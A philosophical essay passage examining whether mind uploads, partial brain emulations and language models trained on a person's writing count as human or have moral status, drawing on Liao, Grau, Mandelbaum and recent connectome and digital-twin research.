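Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma, including destruction, deception and exploitation. They find it very natural to regard her interests as at least comparable in importance to an ordinary human's, partly because scientists in the story have good evidence that she is conscious. They compare her with human beings throughout, arguing, for example, that it is wrong to confine Emma because it is wrong to imprison an innocent person. But these comparisons don't require her to be human, and a footnote suggests that many of the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights seem to apply to any person-like being, whatever it is made of.

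### Four uploads

Emma eventually has an adult's abilities, and Schwitzgebel and Garza also take "normal" human beings as their standard. Capable adults, then, don't seem to need to be human to have full moral status. But most people believe that newborns and people with severe cognitive impairments have full status too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the commonsense view and suggests that no existing account of moral status fully explains it. If these people have full status because they are human, it could matter a great deal whether copies of them are human too.

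Suppose a laboratory has made four emulations, all of which can feel:

- Ruth's upload is a faithful copy of a mentally healthy adult.
- Damaged Ruth comes from a scan that missed the brain regions needed for abstract thought. It enjoys music and fears the dark, but it will never be able to reason.
- Nora's upload is a faithful copy of a woman of forty with a severe cognitive disability. Nora loved her sister and hated loud noises, and she was never able to think about what she ought to do.
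- Sam's upload is a copy of a baby who died the day after he was born.

On a sentience account, all four matter morally. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, argues that a being has moral status if and only if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. A car needs oil and a painting needs protection from vandals, but neither cares what happens to it, so neither has interests that anyone could respect for its own sake. He thinks the same is true of plants, so being alive is not enough for moral status. Nor is it necessary, because a robot that was upset about getting a child to school late would have moral status without being alive.

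The four might still differ in the protection they receive. DeGrazia finds promising, though controversial, the view that persons, beings who see their own lives as a kind of story, have rights beyond basic moral status. These rights would protect them from being sacrificed for the general good. Ruth's upload has such a story, Damaged Ruth may have fragments of one, and Nora's and Sam's uploads probably have none. It would be wrong to torment Sam's upload, but the upload might have no right against being painlessly deleted to benefit others. The same would be true of a living newborn, which is why defenders of the commonsense view want a stronger basis for protection than sentience.

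A stronger view is the species account, on which being human gives someone full moral status whatever they can do. Ruth, Nora and Sam therefore all had full status while they were alive. But if "human" is meant biologically, none of their uploads is human. Few defenders of the account make species membership a requirement for full status, so Ruth's upload can still claim it on the basis of its ability to reason. Nora's upload cannot, so it might have a lower status than Nora had, although it can think, feel and do everything that she could.

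Damaged Ruth's moral status may depend on whether it is Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the idea that people with severe, permanent impairments keep full moral status if they were once able to reason, though it says it is unclear how to defend this. Damaged Ruth would meet that condition if it is Ruth, who reasoned for most of seventy years, but not if it is someone new, who has never reasoned.

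### What is typical of an upload's kind

Another kind-based account gives each being the status that goes with what is *typical* of its kind. Human beings can typically reason, so a human being who cannot do so has the same status as one who can. (Lee and George's view is related, but it appeals to a being's nature rather than to what most members of a group can do.)

For a living person, the relevant kind seems obvious. Nora was also a mammal, but nobody would give her the status that goes with a typical mammal's abilities. Her upload could be classed as a human, an emulation or a computer program, and none of these is obviously the relevant kind.

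If the uploads' kind is human, all four have full moral status. If their kind is emulation, their status depends on what else people have emulated. OpenMind emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys before it built Emma, and if a laboratory ran a billion mouse brains, the typical emulation would be unable to reason. Narrowing the kind to emulations of human brains would help only if most of those worked, and there might be many failed attempts for each success. If their kind is computer program, a typical member is something like a spreadsheet, which has no moral status. Nora's upload would be the same in every case, so it is hard to believe that its rights could depend on how many mice a laboratory had emulated.

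A defender might say that what kind of thing an artifact is depends on what its makers intended. A stopped clock is still a clock, and Damaged Ruth is a failed attempt at a rational being, so perhaps it should have the status of a successful one. But a company could deliberately build an emulation that had feelings and could not reason, so that it would never ask for wages. By the same test, that emulation would be a perfect example of an inferior kind, and makers could reduce what they owed their creations by intending to build inferior ones.

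It seems more reasonable to classify uploads by their origin or organisation, both of which link Nora's upload to human beings. But the original question was whether such links are enough to make an upload human. The account therefore still requires an answer to that question, and under the account that answer is decisive for the three uploads that cannot reason.

### Liao's genetic account

In *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, Liao (2010) tries to secure rights for virtually all human beings without favouring their species. He argues that a being has rights if it has the "genetic basis for moral agency", meaning the genes that underlie the development of abilities needed for moral action, such as rationality and empathy. The genes must be active and working together in the organism, so a few cells in a dish would presumably not qualify. Liao offers this as a sufficient condition, so a being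 without the genes could still have rights on other grounds.

Liao's account differs from one based on potential because someone whose development is permanently blocked by illness loses the potential to become a moral agent but keeps the genes for it. Liao thinks this is usually the case in severe cognitive disability. In many single-gene disorders, certain amino acids build up and poison a brain that was developing normally, and a special diet soon after birth can often prevent the damage. He infers that the genes for moral agency are probably intact and that something else has stopped them from having their usual effect.

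Despite its name, the genetic account does not require genes. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, a reply to critics, Liao (2012) says that an artificial being would have rights if it had something functionally similar to genes, which he calls the physical basis for the development of moral agency. He adds that people who uploaded themselves to a supercomputer could keep their moral status if they had this basis.

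An adult upload may not meet this condition. Genes help to build a brain, whereas a scan records one that is already built. Someone who copied a finished house brick by brick would have a second house but not the architect's plans. Similarly, Ruth's upload has moral agency, but it may lack whatever corresponds to the genes from which her agency developed.

A defender of Liao's account could interpret "basis" broadly enough to include the adult wiring on which moral thought depends, and Ruth's upload would then qualify. It could also qualify if the emulation were detailed enough to include the activity of genes inside her cells. But it would be odd if two uploads had exactly the same thoughts and only the more detailed one met a condition for having rights.

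Ruth's upload does not need to meet this condition, because it can already act morally and presumably has rights for that reason. This reasoning does not apply to the other three.

Sam's upload has the clearest claim to membership in humanity. A newborn's brain has to grow, and software that fixed its structure on the first day would keep it a newborn forever. If the technicians want the upload to grow up, they have to include rules for its brain's development that are functionally similar to the genes that guide a living brain's.

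Nora probably had the genes for moral agency in almost every cell, even though something had blocked their effect. But a scan of her brain records the result of the blockage, so her upload doesn't meet Liao's condition unless the emulation also models her genes, whereas Nora herself does meet it.

Whether Damaged Ruth still has the basis for reasoning depends on the kind of damage. A living person with a brain injury still has an intact genome, but an upload has only its files and the program that runs them. If the files contain the information the upload needs to reason, the basis is present, even if a permanent fault blocks its use. If the scanner never recorded that information, the basis is missing.

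| | Sentience account | Biological species account | Typical-of-its-kind account | Liao's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's upload | Moral status, perhaps with extra rights as a person | No support | Full status if its kind is human | May lack the basis, but already has moral agency |
| Damaged Ruth | Moral status, perhaps without the extra rights | No support | Full status if its kind is human | Rights if the basis is blocked, no support if it is missing |
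| Nora's upload | Moral status, perhaps without the extra rights | No support | Full status if its kind is human | Rights if the emulation models her genes |
| Sam's upload | Moral status, perhaps without the extra rights | No support | Full status if its kind is human | Rights if its brain can grow up |

### Betsy, the cabbage and the lawnmower

In *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, Grau (2010) argues that the difference between a blocked genetic basis for moral agency and a missing one cannot matter as much as Liao's account requires. He imagines a girl, Betsy, who is conscious but will never be a moral agent because radiation has damaged her genes. Doctors assure her parents that the genes for moral agency are intact. Months later, they call to say that they mixed up the tests and Betsy is missing one of those genes. On Liao's account, her parents would have to wonder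 whether she had rights, although her abilities and feelings had not changed.

The laboratory could have to make the same sort of judgment about Damaged Ruth. An engineer might tell Ruth's daughter that a fault had blocked the upload's capacity to reason, then call back to say that the scanner had never captured that capacity. The upload's experience would be the same whichever diagnosis was correct.

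Grau also argues that Liao's account gives rights to things that should not have them. Liao had suggested that if the genes for moral agency were injected into a cabbage and became properly integrated, the result might have rights and might no longer be a cabbage. Grau supposes that this being is then damaged so that it can never think or feel. By Liao's account, it would still have rights and, other things being equal, would take priority over a turtle, a great ape or a grey whale.

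His next example is closer to an upload. Someone equips a lawnmower with hardware and software that are functionally similar to the genetic basis for moral agency, but damage permanently stops them from working. Although the lawnmower will never feel anything, it has the physical basis for moral agency, so it would seem to take priority over Betsy, who can feel. If the scanner had missed what Damaged Ruth needed to reason, the lawnmower would seem to take priority over Damaged Ruth too.

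Grau thinks these results have the same explanation. If software can do what the genes do, then the genes must matter because of what they normally produce, which is moral agency. He concludes that the genetic basis is valuable only as a means to moral agency.

Liao replies that his condition is only sufficient, so Betsy could have rights on other grounds. He also questions whether a being without the genes for moral agency would be human at all, since those genes may be necessary for having a brain. He thinks Grau's own view has the same problem. He imagines a girl called Carin, whose doctors call to say she lacks a gene needed to belong to the human species.

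The reply about Carin works only if genes determine species membership. If ancestry determines it, as many philosophers of biology think, Carin is human because she has human parents, and no test result could change that. In any case, Grau says he means the everyday concept of a human being, not a scientific one. Liao reasonably asks him to explain what that concept includes.

Liao replies to the other examples that the words "cabbage" and "lawnmower" are misleading, because either thing would have changed its nature. He also objects to the added damage. Some people doubt that babies born without most of their brains have rights, and the damage encourages readers to extend that doubt to the cabbage. Without the damage, he sees nothing strange in ranking an alien or a very advanced AI above a turtle. But the damage is a fair test of the account, because Liao claims that the basis is enough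 even when it can never produce moral agency. The account relies on that claim to protect many people with severe disabilities, and the claim also covers the broken machine.

Liao points out that water matters enormously to people even though it is valuable only as a means. But water matters because people can drink it. A basis for agency that will never produce agency is useless as a means, so its importance needs another explanation. Liao declines to offer one because he doubts that anyone can defend an account of rights without circular reasoning.

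Grau prefers to say that being human is itself morally important, though he allows that sentience or the potential for agency might matter more. His view covers Betsy, excludes the cabbage, and leaves open whether a machine could have the same status for some other reason. This is a simpler way to protect everyone who is already human, but it leaves Nora's upload in doubt because nobody knows whether the everyday concept of a human being would include it.

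Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend avoiding this kind of doubt by not creating AIs when it is unclear whether they would deserve the same consideration as human beings. This policy would be a good reason not to run the scan that produced Damaged Ruth. It is more troubling in Nora's case because, if people can survive uploading, a laboratory that followed it might save Ruth but let Nora die because philosophers had not agreed on an account of moral status that covered her copy.

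### Equality and loyalty

Even for Ruth's upload, whose abilities already give it a strong claim, membership might add a reason to treat it as everyone else's equal. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that properties such as sentience and sophisticated thought come in degrees, so a theory based on them needs a threshold. Lee and George worry that a genius would then count for more, and the same worry arises for the ability to set goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, which contrasts people who have more of this ability with someone who can manage only a few simple choices in a lifetime.

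Enhanced uploads would make this problem more urgent. An upload that reasoned far better than any living person could claim to matter more than they do. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that one could treat reason as a threshold that humans already meet, with equal status for everyone above it. Basing equal status on membership of humanity would give the same result more directly, because greater intelligence doesn't make anyone more human. Biological humans might therefore one day have a stronger motive than uploads to insist that both groups belong to one humanity.

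Membership in humanity may be all or nothing, but that alone doesn't make it a basis for equality. Being born on a Tuesday is also all or nothing, and it gives nobody any rights. Someone who bases equality on membership still has to explain why membership matters. Uploads also make it less clear that membership is all or nothing, since a copy can preserve more or less of a person.

Liao doubts that membership in humanity also gives people a reason for special loyalty. He thinks being human is more like belonging to a race, because it is a purely biological relation, than like being a parent, which normally involves love, or belonging to a culture, which usually involves shared values. Ruth's upload has lost the biological relation but may have kept the love and the values, which on Liao's reasoning are better grounds for loyalty. Her daughter could reasonably favour it over a stranger whether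 or not it is human.

The laboratory has special obligations too. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people who create a human-like AI take on responsibilities similar to a parent's and would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger. That would give the laboratory a strong reason to look after Damaged Ruth, since its scan caused the damage.

Loyalty to humanity as such would matter most in a choice between strangers. Suppose a firefighter has time to save either a sleeping patient or a server that holds the only copy of somebody's upload. She knows neither of them, and both can think and feel. Schwitzgebel and Garza would say that the patient's species gives her no reason to choose the patient. If Williams was right that people may favour their own kind, it does give her a reason, unless the upload is human too.

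## How much of a person a copy must carry

If Ruth's upload is human because it continues her, we need to know how much of her it must preserve. Scans miss some details, and a model built from letters misses far more. Parfit counted a person on one day as strongly connected to a person on the next if there are at least half as many direct psychological links between them, such as memories and intentions, as there are over a day in nearly every actual life. But nobody knows how to count these links, or whether the memory of a wedding is one link or a thousand. It is easier to start with what existing copies preserve.

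### What researchers have mapped and simulated

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or connections, between them. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and several for fruit flies. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. They say that mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is not yet possible.

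According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. People had fully checked the tracings of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, reconstructing all of Ruth's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Storing the images would take at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

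Recording a brain at work is harder still. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's individual neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing brain models on ten scales, and none did well on all of them.

Computers can already run simulations as large as a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They took the large-scale layout from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which cannot show individual synapses, and had software fill in the rest. To save computer memory, the program regenerates synapses by rule as needed. Because the synapses come from a rule and not from a record of someone's brain, the simulation doesn't contain any particular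 person's memories, despite its size.

Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people and to train an AI model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). One of their main instruments measures blood oxygen and blood flow, which do not show what single neurons are doing. The model might predict how a brain will respond to a picture, but it would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, because it would not reproduce the brain processes that cause the response.

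There is also little evidence yet that anyone can move a brain's function into a different network. *A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (2026) reports tests on very small systems, including a wiring diagram of 306 neurons. Neural data could be compressed with measurable losses, but the method for transferring function failed, and the receiving network's wiring was repeatedly the cause.

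### Simulated flies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company said it had emulated the fly's complete brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, and connected it to a virtual body. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off itself, and starts to eat.

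Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes joining an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. In a real fly, over a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body. Eon used only a handful and manually set how strongly each affected turning or speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produced the walking. Signals from the eyes reached the brain model but barely affected what the virtual fly did, and learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing. The brain model therefore helped select the fly's actions but did not compute its leg movements.

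Eon Systems cautions that the result does not prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Its head of engineering, Philip Shiu, told The Transmitter for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the model is not a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows why the video proves so little. The researchers connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The fly's body walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring.

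The same thing could happen with a person. Suppose the scan of Ruth's brain was useless, and engineers trained a language model to turn the scan's signals into conversation that sounded like her. Her daughter would hear her mother's voice and turns of phrase, but the scan would contribute no more than the worm did.

Hobbyists have since made simulated flies play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked into these projects and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one music track and made little use of what the fly saw.

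*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative experiment, which involved no training. The researchers built a network of 172,433 cells from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, keeping the settings of an earlier brain model. They put the network in a virtual body, with fixed rules linking smells to sensory neurons and motor neurons to the legs, and released it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls.

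| Condition | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Same number and type of connections for each neuron, but shuffled partners | 18% |
| The fly's own leg commands replayed with its senses off | 2% |

The shuffled network provides the comparison that Eon's video lacked. It performed much worse, so the measured wiring must have contributed something that an arbitrary network would not.

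Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies was already known, and only seven passed outright. One escape pathway did not work until they added an electrical connection that the map had left out. In the part of the brain that stores memories of smells, any odour set off 68 per cent of a class of cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. To fix this, they had to reduce one group of connections to 15 per cent of its original strength. The network could then learn to associate a particular odour with something bad and avoid it.

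So a network built from one fly's wiring can reproduce some of what flies do. But these tests compared the network with flies in general. Nobody checked whether it had inherited a habit or memory peculiar to the female whose brain it came from, which is what matters for a theory based on continuity. Similarly, a copy of Ruth that could walk, talk and find the kitchen might not have any of her memories.

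### Testing a copy against its original

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the person whose brain it came from, and suggest testing it at two levels.

At the network level, engineers would compare how often neurons fire, how the timing of their signals varies, how their activity is correlated, and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. These checks can reveal faults that nobody would notice in conversation. For instance, if the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons start firing together when they should not.

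The second set of tests concerns the person. Psychologists already have standard tests of memory, attention, planning, language and social understanding. Linssen and Koene would add personal ones, such as recalling particular events or showing skill in one's profession. The upload should perform as the original person would, not as well as possible. If Ruth was dyslexic, an upload of her that read fluently would fail.

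For this to work, someone would have to test Ruth thoroughly before she died. The best memory questions would be about things she never wrote down, since a model trained on her diaries could answer the others. Linssen and Koene also suggest testing the upload very soon after it starts, because leaving a biological body behind might change what a person wants and values. A change of outlook a year later could come from a copying error or from the way Ruth herself would have responded to living in a robot.

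Software that traces neurons in a brain scan sometimes misses connections. If synapses store memories, as neuroscientists generally suppose, these gaps could erase or distort memories, leaving the upload with something like amnesia. Running the software for longer would find more of the missing connections, with diminishing returns. How much of her past Ruth kept could therefore depend on how much computing time she had paid for. Linssen and Koene foresee companies selling cheaper and more expensive grades of emulation, and call for legal minimum standards.

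But they do not specify a minimum. There is no agreed set of tests and no agreed passing score. Linssen and Koene say that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient, and they assume that emulation will work and preserve the person. Ruth's daughter could learn from more testing how closely the upload resembled her mother, but not how close it had to be, because that depends on which theory of survival is true.

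### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that even a perfect connectome would be enough for a mind. He points to neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave and can switch a whole circuit on or off. In *C. elegans*, they can affect every neuron and synapse, but a wiring diagram doesn't show these effects. Drugs can make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering any connections. Two emulations could therefore have the same wiring while one is content and the other is terrified.

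Mandelbaum thinks this leaves defenders of uploading with two options. They can accept that consciousness needs biological hardware, in which case software will never have it. Or they can say the organisation that matters lies below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. Uploading would then be possible in principle, but it would require vastly more data, and if every molecule had to be copied, the project would be hopeless for a very long time.

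Mandelbaum also worries that an upload without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Ruth's upload, for example, could ask after her daughter without wanting to know the answer. Many philosophers think that a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. If so, the upload might not have beliefs either, and Mandelbaum says uploads like this would be "just giant calculators".

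The evidence about neuromodulators is a good reason to reject emulations that copy wiring alone. It is a weaker objection to uploading in general, because Sandberg and Bostrom never claimed that wiring would be enough, and a simulation can include serotonin. The argument about motive is more speculative, because it assumes that the upload has no feelings, which Mandelbaum does not claim to have proved, and that desire is impossible without feelings.

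His evidence suggests that memory and temperament could be separated in a copy. If a scan captured Ruth's synapses but not her chemistry, the upload might remember her whole life but have someone else's moods. It might recall loving her garden but no longer care about it. Under theories of continuity that emphasise memory, the upload would probably still be Ruth after an unfortunate change, but under those that emphasise character, it might not be.

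### Whether a copy needs its original's body

People disagree about how much a brain can do without its own body. Mandelbaum considers the missing body a small problem, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely also supply it with senses, a way of moving and some objects to interact with. Brunton and colleagues are more cautious. They think animal intelligence comes from the interaction between nervous system and body, and that an unrealistic link between the two makes a model meaningless even if it represents each of them accurately.

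The results from Minnick and colleagues support part of each position. When they replayed the virtual fly's leg commands with its senses off, it found almost nothing, so the brain needed constant feedback from a body. But the brain's wiring worked well in a body that was not its own, a standard model that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. The wiring did not work perfectly, since extra drive to the legs on one side turned the virtual fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

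Mandelbaum himself mentions that steroid hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs affect how people behave. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the body is a minor obstacle, because a robot with cameras and motors would give Ruth's upload sight and movement but no adrenal glands, and her brain had spent seventy years adjusting to signals from her own organs.

Engineers could simulate the organs as well, so the upload would need the right signals but not living flesh to produce them. People go through puberty and menopause, lose limbs and receive transplanted organs, and we still regard them as the same people. If continuity can survive those changes, the signals would not have to match Ruth's exactly. A poor match might still make the upload miserable, or less like Ruth than we would expect from the scan alone.

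Žalec raises a separate objection, that consciousness depends on a living body. If he is right, simulating glands more accurately would not help, because without consciousness the copy could not feel their effects.

### Models trained on a person's words

Copying what a person says is much easier. An early example was a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, made while he was alive. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained the language model GPT-3 further on Dennett's writings and asked both him and the model ten philosophical questions. They then showed people Dennett's answer to each question among four from the model. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 20 per cent. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than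 they chose his.

The experts did better than chance, but not as well as most people would expect. The model had clearly learned how Dennett wrote about topics he often discussed. The test did not cover whether it contained any information about his life that he had never published, or whether it cared about the questions.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) worked on a larger scale in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give consistent answers. They repeated their earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time, and the models matched those answers about 69 per cent of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the widely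 quoted result that the models were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing their answers.

Models given only basic facts about someone, such as age, sex and politics, scored 71 per cent on the same measure, so the interview added 14 percentage points. Much of the agreement therefore did not depend on knowing the individual, and a score of 85 per cent does not mean that a model reproduced 85 per cent of the person.

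Later tests had less favorable results. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI "twins" built from extensive earlier data on each person, in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins perfectly matched how people ranked against one another, and 0 would mean no relationship. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal information helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answers.

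A model's answers can agree with people's at a high rate and still correlate weakly with them. If nine people in ten say they love their children, a model that always predicts that answer will be right about nearly everyone but won't identify the exceptions. Someone who wants a copy of Ruth presumably wants it to preserve the ways she differed from other women of seventy, which the twins capture worst.

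Even perfect agreement would leave out a good deal. Suppose Ruth and the model both say that she has forgiven her brother. Ruth says it because she remembers the quarrel and no longer minds. The model says it because of patterns in what she wrote. Three further questions would remain about the model:

- Does it have Ruth's memories? Her diary is a trace of the quarrel, but only of the parts she chose to record.
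- Does it have her motives? A person who has forgiven her brother may telephone him when nobody has asked her to. A model that only replies to questions gives no sign of wanting to.
- Does it experience anything? Its answers cannot settle this, since it learned from people who talk about their feelings.

Agreement is not necessary for survival either. If a stroke had left Ruth unable to speak or write, she would have failed every survey, but she could still have remembered her wedding and loved her daughter.

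*MIT Technology Review* has covered models of this sort, using Rothblatt's term "mindclones". A reprint of the article, *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), lists their status as "Available in unconscious formats". That is a fair description of the market, but it assumes that the models are not conscious, which no survey of opinions could test.

### Three copies of Ruth

Imagine that Ruth's family has three copies of her. The first is a full emulation of her brain, including its chemistry as well as its wiring. The second is an emulation without her autobiographical memory, which the scan failed to capture. It speaks as she did, knows that Paris is in France, loses its temper over the same things and can still knit, but it cannot recall any event from her life. The third is a language model trained on fifty years of her diaries, which can describe her wedding in detail.

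| | Does it continue Ruth? | Does it descend from her in a way that makes it human? |
|---|---|---|
| Full emulation | Yes, if it has a mind | Perhaps, if copying is enough like having a child |
| Emulation without her life memories | Disputed | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| Model trained on her diaries | Almost certainly not | Only if any derivation will do |

On the continuity view, the full emulation is the easy case because, if it has a mind, it is psychologically continuous with Ruth. That continuity may not be enough to make it human, however.

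Whether the second copy is still Ruth depends on how much of her a copy must carry. If memory is what links a person to her past, as Locke's account suggests, the copy is a new person with Ruth's temperament. But most modern versions of the view also count character, beliefs and skills, and the copy has almost all of these. Cases of memory loss through injury give some support to these broader versions. When Scott Bolzan could remember nothing of his past, his family did not conclude that he had died. But he still had the same body, so the case does not show that character alone would be enough.

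If the scan lost Ruth's memory of her wedding, the copy could still learn from her diaries that she married on a wet Saturday. It would know this much as it knows that Paris is in France, without remembering the damp shoes or the smell of the church. Some psychological theorists accept any reliable cause of a memory, and a diary is fairly reliable, but reading one produces a belief about the wedding rather than a memory of it. The copy could use the biography it had read, and perhaps form new intentions based on it, but reading would not restore the lost memory.

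The diary model would answer questions about Ruth's life better than the second copy, and might fool a distant cousin for longer. Few people would accept that this gives it the better claim to be Ruth, because the second copy has the dispositions that produced her behaviour, while the model has only a record of some of the results. Even if the model were conscious, its connection with her would be like that of a biographer who had come to believe he was his subject.

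The descent view treats the first two copies alike. Children are born with none of their parents' memories, so the gap in the second copy's memory is no reason to deny that it is Ruth's offspring. If anything, the second copy is more like a child than the full emulation is, since it would have to make a life of its own. The descent view therefore doesn't require a minimum of shared memory. It does need a threshold for how human a descendant's mind must be, but the second copy's mind is as human as the first's.

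The diary model is harder to classify. It came from Ruth, so anyone who thinks derivation is enough must count it as a member of humanity. Those who also require a human kind of mind can exclude it for now.

### Whether a digital doppelgänger extends a life

Some writers have said that models like these could let people outlive their bodies. An early article from the IEET, a technology think tank, called this inevitable once people had mindclones, and said that "our souls will now be able to outlast our bodies".

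In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2025) use "digital doppelgänger" to mean an AI copy of a particular person, such as a language model trained on that person's data. They accept that, under the leading philosophical theories, such a copy may not literally extend anyone's existence as a person, but they argue that it could still provide some of what people want from a longer life.

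We can test this by asking who benefits. Ruth might have wanted to live longer to see her grandchildren grow up, give them advice and finish a history of her village. The diary model could give the advice, which would benefit her grandchildren, and perhaps finish the history, which would benefit her neighbours. If people have an interest in their projects succeeding even after they die, Ruth would benefit too, in a way, but she would not see her grandchildren grow up.

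A literary executor can finish a dead author's book, sometimes very well, and nobody says that this extends the author's life. A defender could point out that the model draws on far more of Ruth than any executor could and works in her own style, but this only makes it a better executor. It would be an extension of Ruth if something on the inside had continued, and its successes with village history are not evidence of that.

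The claim is more plausible for a copy that has a mind. If the emulation without Ruth's life memories enjoys her grandchildren's company, someone is enjoying it, and whether that someone is Ruth is again the disputed question of continuity. Iglesias, Earp and colleagues rightly distinguish the doppelgängers people can buy today from more speculative ones. A grieving family, or a company selling doppelgängers, may wrongly apply arguments for the speculative kind to those available now.

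### When derivation proves too much

If deriving from a human were enough to make Ruth's upload human, many ordinary AI systems would be human too. Companies train large language models on the writing of millions of people, and spam filters on people's email. Hanson is willing to call such systems our descendants, but hardly anyone thinks they are all members of humanity.

One reply is that the data must come from a single person, which would include Ruth's upload and exclude a general-purpose chatbot. But this rule would also include things nobody wants to count, such as a program that predicts Ruth's sleep from her watch data, and exclude Emma, the imaginary emulation built from many volunteers' scans. It is also hard to see why a single source should matter so much, when every child has two parents and learns to speak from dozens of people.

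The rule is hard to apply even to person-trained models. Park and colleagues gave each interview transcript to a language model that had already learned English, and much else, from strangers. A model trained on Ruth's diaries would normally start in the same way, so nearly everything it could do would come from other people and only a little from Ruth.

A better reply is that the derivation must pass through the brain. Defenders presumably mean that the builders must copy the brain itself, since the literal wording excludes nothing when even every sentence in Ruth's diary passed through her brain. This requirement would exclude chatbots and diary models and admit uploads, partial uploads and Emma.

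However, brain data can go into a system without making it anything like a person. The Stanford model will learn from recordings of living human brains, and its makers do not suggest that it will be a member of humanity. The digital sphinx contained a real animal's wiring, but that wiring did no more than a random network could have done. To exclude such cases, the rule must require that the copied organisation still works as it did in the brain and produces the system's thinking. This requirement is sensible, but it replaces a test of the system's origin with a test of how it works.

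A defender could require both the right organisation and the right origin. Minnick and colleagues derived their simulated fly's network from the nervous system of one real fly, and her wiring guides the simulation to the odours. Although far from complete, the simulation meets every other condition on the list. Yet no entomologist would count it as a fruit fly, and completing it would not obviously change that.

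The defender can say that flies are a bad comparison, because what makes something a fly is its biology, while what matters about being human is having a certain sort of mind. That may well be true, but then the defender has to show that Ruth's upload has such a mind, and its coming from Ruth is at most evidence that it does.
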